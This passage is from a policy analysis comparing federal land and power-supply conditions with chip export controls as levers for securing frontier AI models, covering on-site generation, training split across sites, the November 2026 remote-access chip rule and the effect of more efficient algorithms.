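| Dugway, Utah | Not given by the Army | Fiscal year 2029 | Conditional agreement with CyrusOne |
| Interior Department land in six western states | 12 proposals on at least 17,600 acres | Not announced | Early stages |

POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* gives the Paducah date as 2032, while KIRO 7's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* gives 2031. The three projects with published capacities add up to about 13 gigawatts. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the research company Cleanview, puts 90 gigawatts at more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity, which implies a total of less than 360 gigawatts. The federal share is therefore around 4 percent, or about 1 percent without Ohio. Companies will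 never build much of the planned capacity, including much of the capacity in the federal projects.

The Ohio campus is the only visible case of federal land attracting a frontier developer. OpenAI leased it in August, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). It is unclear how much of the campus is federal. AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) places it on the site of a closed uranium plant, while a draft term sheet from Pike County (2026) describes land "at and around" the site. If the Energy Department owns the core of the campus, it had a rare chance to ask a frontier developer for model security, but there is no public sign that it asked.

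Any developer with enough money can use private land. The largest campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, although a grid connection can take longer. The developer still needs zoning and building permits, which are getting harder to get. More than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centers in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump Expands His Plan to Have Data Centers Take Over Public Lands* (2026). In the first quarter, disputes and other obstacles interrupted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion.

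Projects on federal land can face such disputes too. Truthout's *There Are 0 Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that an Interior Department judge put a Nevada project on hold in September after a city and environmental groups challenged it.

### On-site generation

Thomas found 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power. Of their 90 gigawatts, only about 2 were running by mid-2026. Another 36 percent of the capacity had permits, and 60 percent existed only as announcements or early plans. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a similar gap worldwide, with 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running and about 114 planned.

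The local utility told Vantage, the developer of a data center in Sterling, Virginia, that a grid connection would take many years. Vantage brought in eight gas turbines with a combined capacity of 132 megawatts and has run the site on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. It plans to connect to the grid eventually. xAI moved faster at its first Memphis site, where mobile generators helped it switch on its first chips about four months after work began.

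Waiting times depend on the kind of generator. Some buyers of the largest and most efficient gas turbines must wait until the early 2030s, and only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use them. The others rely on smaller machines, including truck-mounted turbines, ship engines and rebuilt Boeing 747 engines. In January 2026, a developer in West Virginia ordered 2 gigawatts of Caterpillar engines for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. That is much quicker than a seven-year wait for a grid connection, though nobody has yet run such engines at this scale.

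Small generators burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and a site without a grid connection needs spare machines and batteries. Public estimates of the total extra cost are scarce, but one purchase indicates the price of equipment. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Abilene campus, ordered 1.21 gigawatts of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, and at that rate the turbines cost little more than a month of revenue.

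A government's bargaining position depends partly on how much more developers would pay for on-site power than for grid power. In the earlier 1-gigawatt example, if on-site power cost $100 per megawatt-hour, including turbines, and grid power cost $50, generating on site would add about $1.8 billion over four years.

- If the developer's only alternative is to wait an extra 12 months for the grid, it would accept a condition that costs up to $12 billion.
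- If it can open just as early with its own turbines, it would accept no more than $1.8 billion.

The security terms in that example cost $5.5 billion, including the cost of a three-month delay. With turbines available, the developer would accept those terms only if the government's fast track delivered power almost four months sooner than on-site generation.

Frontier AI developers are well placed to avoid the grid conditions by using on-site power. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of it, according to Thomas. Data center developers without a tenant find this much harder. Fermi America planned a huge private power system in Texas, but it had no tenant by June and couldn't raise the money to build it.

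Developers that generate power on site still need some approvals. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant at an OpenAI and Oracle campus, and Thomas expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt plant. Nebius must deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages under a $17.4 billion contract, and seven of them depend on that plant. A state could use such permits as leverage if its legislature gave the permitting agency a role in AI safety. Ohio, by contrast, has a 45-day approval process for on-site plants that requires no public hearing.

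The federal government has less leverage. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines under the Natural Gas Act, but the Supreme Court read that law's purposes narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*.

### Building abroad

The best-known Gulf project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. It is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster inside a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts originally scheduled for 2026. The Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In a related agreement with the US government, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance American data centers at least as large as those it hosts, and to bring its rules on protecting American technology closer to US rules.

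IFP wrote in 2025 that Gulf countries attract AI companies with cheap fossil fuel and with state investment funds that can pay construction costs upfront. The investment funds are probably the stronger attraction. Electricity is such a small part of a data center's cost that even free power would save little, whereas a wealthy partner can supply the tens of billions of dollars a gigawatt campus needs.

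The schedule for Abu Dhabi was no faster than the best American ones. Other countries may be slower, because in many markets the power system can't meet the new demand within five years, according to Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026). A developer building abroad also needs the host government's approval, a local partner and, in most places, a US export licence for the chips, so a company that leaves to avoid the conditions may still have to negotiate with the US government.

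This route is also the worst for security. IFP argues that thieves are less likely to try to steal from an American data center, and less likely to succeed, because US intelligence agencies can help protect it. A condition strict enough to drive a developer to the Gulf could leave the developer's models easier to steal than if there were no condition.

### Splitting training across sites

A developer could also divide one training run among several smaller campuses. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers, and Microsoft has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can train a model together. Thomas's claim that all the computers must be in one place is therefore too strong.

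The technical difficulty is communication between sites. If two sites trained a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes and exchanged an update of that size every second, they would need a link that carries 16 terabits a second, which is very expensive over long distances. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then shares only the combined changes. Google DeepMind researchers tested it in 2023 with eight groups of computers and matched the results of ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. With that reduction, the two sites would need only 32 gigabits a second, which a single long-distance fiber connection can carry.

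The researchers used models far smaller than a frontier model, so it is uncertain how much quality or speed would be lost at full scale. Rental prices suggest that large single sites still have an advantage. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote in November that prices were rising for large connected blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. Musk's company rents out large blocks, so he has an interest in making this claim.

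For now, only companies with several campuses and very skilled engineers can use this route. It saves time if smaller sites can get power sooner, but each one needs its own permits, power contract and security. Every site that holds a copy of the model also gives thieves another place to attack.

Splitting a project across sites mainly helps a developer stay below a size limit. A developer planning 1 gigawatt of capacity would need 14 sites to keep each one under the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas, and more than 50 to keep each one under NERC's draft threshold of 20 megawatts. Few developers would accept that much extra work to avoid a moderate obligation, so a low threshold would discourage splitting.

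### What scarce power does to the government's leverage

The shortage of grid power can support either side of the argument. On one reading, it makes a fast track to the grid very valuable, and the small amount of on-site power running today suggests that many developers have no quick substitute. Cleanview expects about 3 gigawatts of on-site power by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 gigawatts a year later. If the total is closer to 5, permits and equipment would still hold back most on-site projects, and an offer of early grid power would attract many bidders.

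The shortage may instead lead developers to do without the grid. Developers announced 92 percent of the on-site capacity in Thomas's study after the start of 2025. A developer that has bought turbines can't recover that money by joining the grid later. In the 1-gigawatt example, turbines account for about $1 billion of the $1.8 billion extra cost. After buying them, the developer would save only about $0.8 billion by switching to grid power, so it would have even less reason to accept conditions.

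Many developers still want to connect to the grid eventually. Meta's data center in El Paso will run on 813 small generators for its first five years and may then connect. But data centers that serve customers need the grid most, because customers notice interruptions. Training, the main focus of the safety conditions, can most easily do without the grid because a run can stop and resume from its last saved copy.

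How easily developers can avoid the conditions depends on timing. A government has its best chance of getting a developer to accept them before the developer orders generators, and that chance shrinks as generator manufacturers expand and more on-site plants open. A fast track that opens in 2028 would face much stronger competition from on-site power than one available in 2026.

### Optional conditions or one rule for every large load

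If a condition is optional, the companies with the weakest security are the most likely to decline it, because they would have to spend the most to comply. The Institute for Progress accepts this temporarily because its fast-track terms could take effect at least a year before NERC's standards for large data centers.

A rule for every large customer on the grid would remove the advantage of choosing private land. It would not cover campuses with no grid connection, and developers in West Virginia and Utah plan campuses of several gigawatts that would run entirely on their own power. The rule would also give other developers another reason to build off the grid. The Institute for Progress points out that households and businesses can lose when developers do this, because fewer customers share the fixed cost of power lines.

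The cost depends on what the rule requires. Basic protection for load controls is fairly cheap, and any large site could disturb the grid, so it makes sense to require that protection everywhere. But protecting all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list against state hackers would cost about $51 billion at the example's $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and more in practice because many of the buildings are already finished. Much of that money would go to data centers that never hold a frontier model.

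A narrower rule could apply to any company that trains or stores a frontier model, regardless of the site's size or power source. It would cover developers that build on private land, generate their own power or split training across sites, and its total cost would be lower. A developer could avoid it only by training abroad, where it would still need American chips. The rule would need an act of Congress, and companies would have more reason to oppose it because they would not get power faster in return.

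## Does control over power give as much leverage as control over chips?

AI developers can find other land and other sources of power, but nearly all developers need advanced chips that only a few companies can make. The United States already controls exports of those chips, which gives it more leverage over foreign developers than electricity does. Export controls give it little leverage over American developers, because companies can sell chips inside the country without an export licence.

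### Four properties that make chips easy to govern

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Their reasons are that hardware can be detected and counted, that people can be denied access to it, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Electricity and land share some of these properties.

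A large AI system is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a big building with a lot of power and cooling. Electricity and land use are at least as easy to detect as chips, since they are much of the reason anyone can find the chips. A gigawatt campus needs substations, permits and construction crews, and it can't move, whereas servers can be smuggled. But finding a campus doesn't reveal which models are on it. Sastry and colleagues note that learning this would require the data center's owner to monitor its computers and report how customers use them.

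Whoever holds chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. A cloud company can drop one customer and keep serving the rest, but a power cut stops everyone on the campus. A government controls exported chips best before the sale, because afterwards the buyer has them, whereas a grid customer depends on its supplier for as long as it operates.

Electricity use is easy to measure, but it indicates computing power only roughly, because newer chips do more calculations with the same energy. An inspector can get a better estimate by counting the chips and looking up their speed, but can learn almost nothing about computing power from the size of the site.

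The clearest advantage of controlling chips is that a few companies dominate their supply. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center graphics chips. The United States, by contrast, has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, and a developer can also buy its own generators. A utility may be the only supplier in its area, but that gives it little leverage over a developer that is still choosing between states.

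### What the United States now lets China buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses chip exports. Until November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company, anywhere, whose headquarters or parent company was in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

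The United States still bans sales of its best AI chips to China. In January 2026, however, BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the supply for American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers for domestic use.
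- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25 percent tariff.

None of these conditions covers the safety of the models that a buyer trains. The laboratory tests the chip, and the tariff raises money.

BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but reportedly held off buying them after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026). Nvidia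 later reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November it announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them to China.

Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier for the similar H100, they would draw 840 megawatts, almost the full capacity of a gigawatt campus. Washington can refuse to license a sale, but it can't make Beijing accept one, and a buyer that doesn't want the chips has no reason to accept conditions on them.

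Like lease terms, chip export controls depend on officials willing to enforce them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Smuggling and location checks

Smugglers evade export controls on chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The case proves that smuggling happens but not how much of it succeeds.

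A larger suspected case of chip diversion to China involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed leader.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, and Tang reports that the Senate was still considering chip-tracking proposals in November 2026. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location. This would help detect a chip that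 has moved from Malaysia to China, but it wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

### The November rule on rented chips

That kind of remote use became a large business. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that from October 2023 sellers could not send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether that covered rented computing. Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers.

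BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips will go to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other restricted countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 1 megawatt of demand. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

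The rule also makes chip controls work somewhat like a lease, because they can still apply after the chips are installed. If a foreign data center later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit, its owner or operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, but the operator's exporter must report those arrangements.

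BIS's main threat against a data center in Malaysia is to withhold future chips, since it can't enter the site to switch off the ones already there. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or tighter licensing. The rule already requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

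Like FERC, BIS risks going beyond what its statute covers, and a court may have to decide whether it has. The bureau had previously advised that export rules didn't cover computing services, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which passed the House but hasn't become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

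### Security terms in chip deals

Biden's infrastructure order would have offered land in return for security, and the United States has tried a similar trade abroad with chips. In the same week as that order, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule made it easier for approved data center operators to get chips if they met conditions on security and access, and it added a control on exports of advanced model weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

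Operators never had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the withdrawal removed both the special status for approved data centers and the control on model weights.

Agreements with Gulf companies still include security terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't specify them in its announcement, so outsiders can't compare them with RAND's security levels. The November 2026 rule adds a licence requirement for the Emirates but exempts deals involving only certain preapproved companies. BIS could make strong data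 center security a condition of preapproval.

American developers can buy the same chips without accepting such terms, so a campus in Abu Dhabi may have security obligations to the US government that a campus in Texas doesn't.

### What a gigawatt of chips would reveal

A cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cabinet's other equipment. If cooling and electrical losses add 10 percent, each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, and a 1-gigawatt campus can run about 500,000 of them. If they add 30 percent, the campus can run about 425,000. Both figures fit Huang's 2025 estimate that 10 gigawatts would power 4 to 5 million chips.

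The same campus could run about 700,000 of the older H100s. With Blackwell chips, it would still do about 1.8 times as many calculations per second, based on Nvidia's published speeds. An official who knew only the campus's power use could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by almost half.

Suppose an operator in Texas rents 400,000 of its 500,000 Blackwell chips to one developer training a frontier model, and the rest to companies that run chatbots.

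| Source | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Total demand and, with fast enough readings, signs of a large training run | The customers, the type of chip and the model |
| Lease of a federal site | The operator, plus any customers and training plans that the lease makes it disclose | Training at other sites |
| Chip export licence | Nothing, because nobody exported the chips | The whole campus |

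If the campus were in Malaysia, a licence application would identify the chips, their number and the buyer. BIS would also expect the exporter to check whether any large customer had a Chinese parent company, but it wouldn't learn what the customers were training.

The operator's own records would be more useful than any of these. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Software that analysed such records, along with measurements from the machines, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A lease could give an agency access to these records, which would help it work out which developer to ask about which training run.

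### The two levers compared

| Question | Chip export controls | Power and site conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | About 45 countries, plus companies from restricted countries wherever they operate abroad | One site, utility area or state at a time |
| Gatekeepers | One licensing agency and a few chip companies | Land agencies, FERC, state commissions and thousands of utilities |
| Stage | Before shipment and, since November 2026, when a data center starts serving restricted customers | Before construction, then during operation |
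| Substitutes | Older or Chinese chips, smuggling, and renting below the limit | Private land, on-site power and sites abroad |
| Precision | Can single out a company, a chip type or about 1 megawatt of computing | Usually covers a whole campus |
| Withdrawing access | Hard once the chips are abroad, though BIS can refuse new ones | Fast for grid power, slow for a lease, weak if the site has generators |
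| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, with doubts about rented computing | Leasing laws and state utility laws; the Federal Power Act for grid security |
| Effect on rivals | Slows foreign developers but encourages China to make its own chips | Burdens American builders that accept, unless early power makes up for the cost |

Chip controls mostly keep chips from foreign buyers, while power conditions mostly bind companies that build in the United States. Conditions on a federal land lease in Kentucky would do almost nothing to keep China from training a frontier model. Export licences can help a government get an American company to protect its models only if that company also builds abroad.

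### Which lever works better at home?

The best argument for using power and land is that the Energy Department could put a security standard in its next lease, while requiring a licence to buy chips inside the United States would need an act of Congress. The government can also offer power and land as an incentive. A developer might accept an inspection in return for opening a year earlier, but it already gets chips without one. A lease condition also gives China no new reason to build its own chip industry.

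A campus in West Virginia that generates all its power with its own engines still has to buy processors. If Congress required a security certificate before anyone could deliver more than 10,000 advanced chips to an American buyer, the rule would cover data centers on private land and those with off-grid power. It could also cover a training run split among several sites, if it counted all of a company's purchases together. Google designs its own chips, so the rule would have to cover chips that a company makes for itself.

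In principle, this makes a domestic chip rule stronger than a power condition. However, a Congress willing to pass such a rule could also regulate frontier developers directly, and chip sales would then mainly be a convenient point for checking compliance. Until Congress does either, federal land is the more practical lever, even though it covers few projects.

Controls on power and chips can also support each other. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If a data center imports 50,000 Blackwell chips, it should draw about 100 megawatts when they are all in use. If it never draws more than 30 megawatts, as many as 35,000 of them may be idle, in storage or in another country. Inspectors could use gaps like this to decide which sites to check first. A gap wouldn't prove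 smuggling, since the site may be waiting for a bigger grid connection, and a smuggler could hide one by running old chips to keep power use up.

Using the same security standard for chip licences and federal leases would help even more. If the licence for chips in the Gulf required the same protection for model weights as an American federal lease, a developer couldn't save money on security by moving there. The Commerce Department could put such a term in its Gulf approvals, but American federal leases don't yet have a standard for it to match.

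### Critics of governing AI through computing

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that hardware can support a wider system of AI governance. He thinks the chip controls have worked reasonably well but could fail in the long run, because they push China to invest in its own chips. Once China can make leading chips, the United States loses its leverage. He also argues that the controls keep expanding. They began as limits on a narrow range of products, and within about two years the Diffusion Rule covered data centers in every country.

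Events since then partly support him. The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule but replaced it with another rule that applies to data centers worldwide. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also suggest that it will give up some computing power to help its own chipmakers. Yet Chinese companies went to great trouble to rent American chips, so domestic ones were evidently not an adequate substitute.

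Ball objects to domestic hardware controls on privacy and security grounds. Chips that checked what their users were computing could detect misuse, including misuse of models whose weights are public, but he argues that they would at the least put a government-mandated weakness in every advanced chip, and at worst let officials watch all AI computing. Chips that can enforce rules would also take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, according to an estimate Ansari cites.

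Ball makes an exception for the kind of trade IFP proposed, calling faster federal permits in return for strict data center cybersecurity a "pro-social and eminently achievable goal". But he objects that this covers only a small part of what AI governance has to do, which includes testing models and watching for misuse.

His own proposal is also an optional trade. AI companies that submitted to inspection by government-authorised private bodies would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This incentive has an advantage over power because the protection would apply wherever the company built, so even a developer with its own turbines might want it. But the protection is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to lose such lawsuits, and it takes a remedy away from people whom a model has harmed.

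People who want far stricter limits on AI are also uncertain about these levers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favor building the ability to halt frontier AI worldwide and would rely heavily on controlling chips, but they list "How viable is compute governance?" as an open research question, along with what levers exist besides computing and security. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" for dangerous training runs that uses chip registries, production limits and hardware restrictions, but they list no mechanism that cuts off electricity.

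### More efficient training weakens both levers

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Ball puts the improvement at about 400 percent a year. Suppose the requirement falls to a quarter each year, and a developer needs a gigawatt of H100s for three months to train a dangerous model today. The table shows the size of the campus that could train an equally capable model in the same time, also using H100s.

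| Years from now | Power | H100 chips | Threshold it no longer reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 megawatts | 700,000 | None |
| 1 | 250 megawatts | 175,000 | None |
| 2 | 63 megawatts | 44,000 | Texas's 75 megawatts for large customers |
| 3 | 16 megawatts | 11,000 | NERC's draft 20 megawatts |
| 5 | 1 megawatt | 700 | The November chip rule's limit of about 750 |

Power rules would stop covering the model two or three years before the chip rule did. More efficient chips would make each power rule stop covering it even sooner, because the same calculations would need fewer megawatts. A 16-megawatt site also looks like an ordinary data center, so it would be harder to find.

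Leading developers will probably use the savings to train better models instead of building smaller campuses. The largest sites are still growing quickly, and controls on power and chips would both continue to cover the newest models. But they would no longer limit access to the abilities of last year's models as more companies became able to reproduce them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower their computing threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. BIS could do this with its limit on rented chips. Texas and NERC chose their thresholds to protect the grid, and a small data center doesn't become more dangerous to the grid because its models have improved. Lower limits would also cover universities and ordinary businesses, which is why Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing.

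Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen. Thirty-six H100s would draw about 50 kilowatts, well below every threshold in the table, so someone who stole a model's weights could run it without a power agreement or a large shipment of chips.
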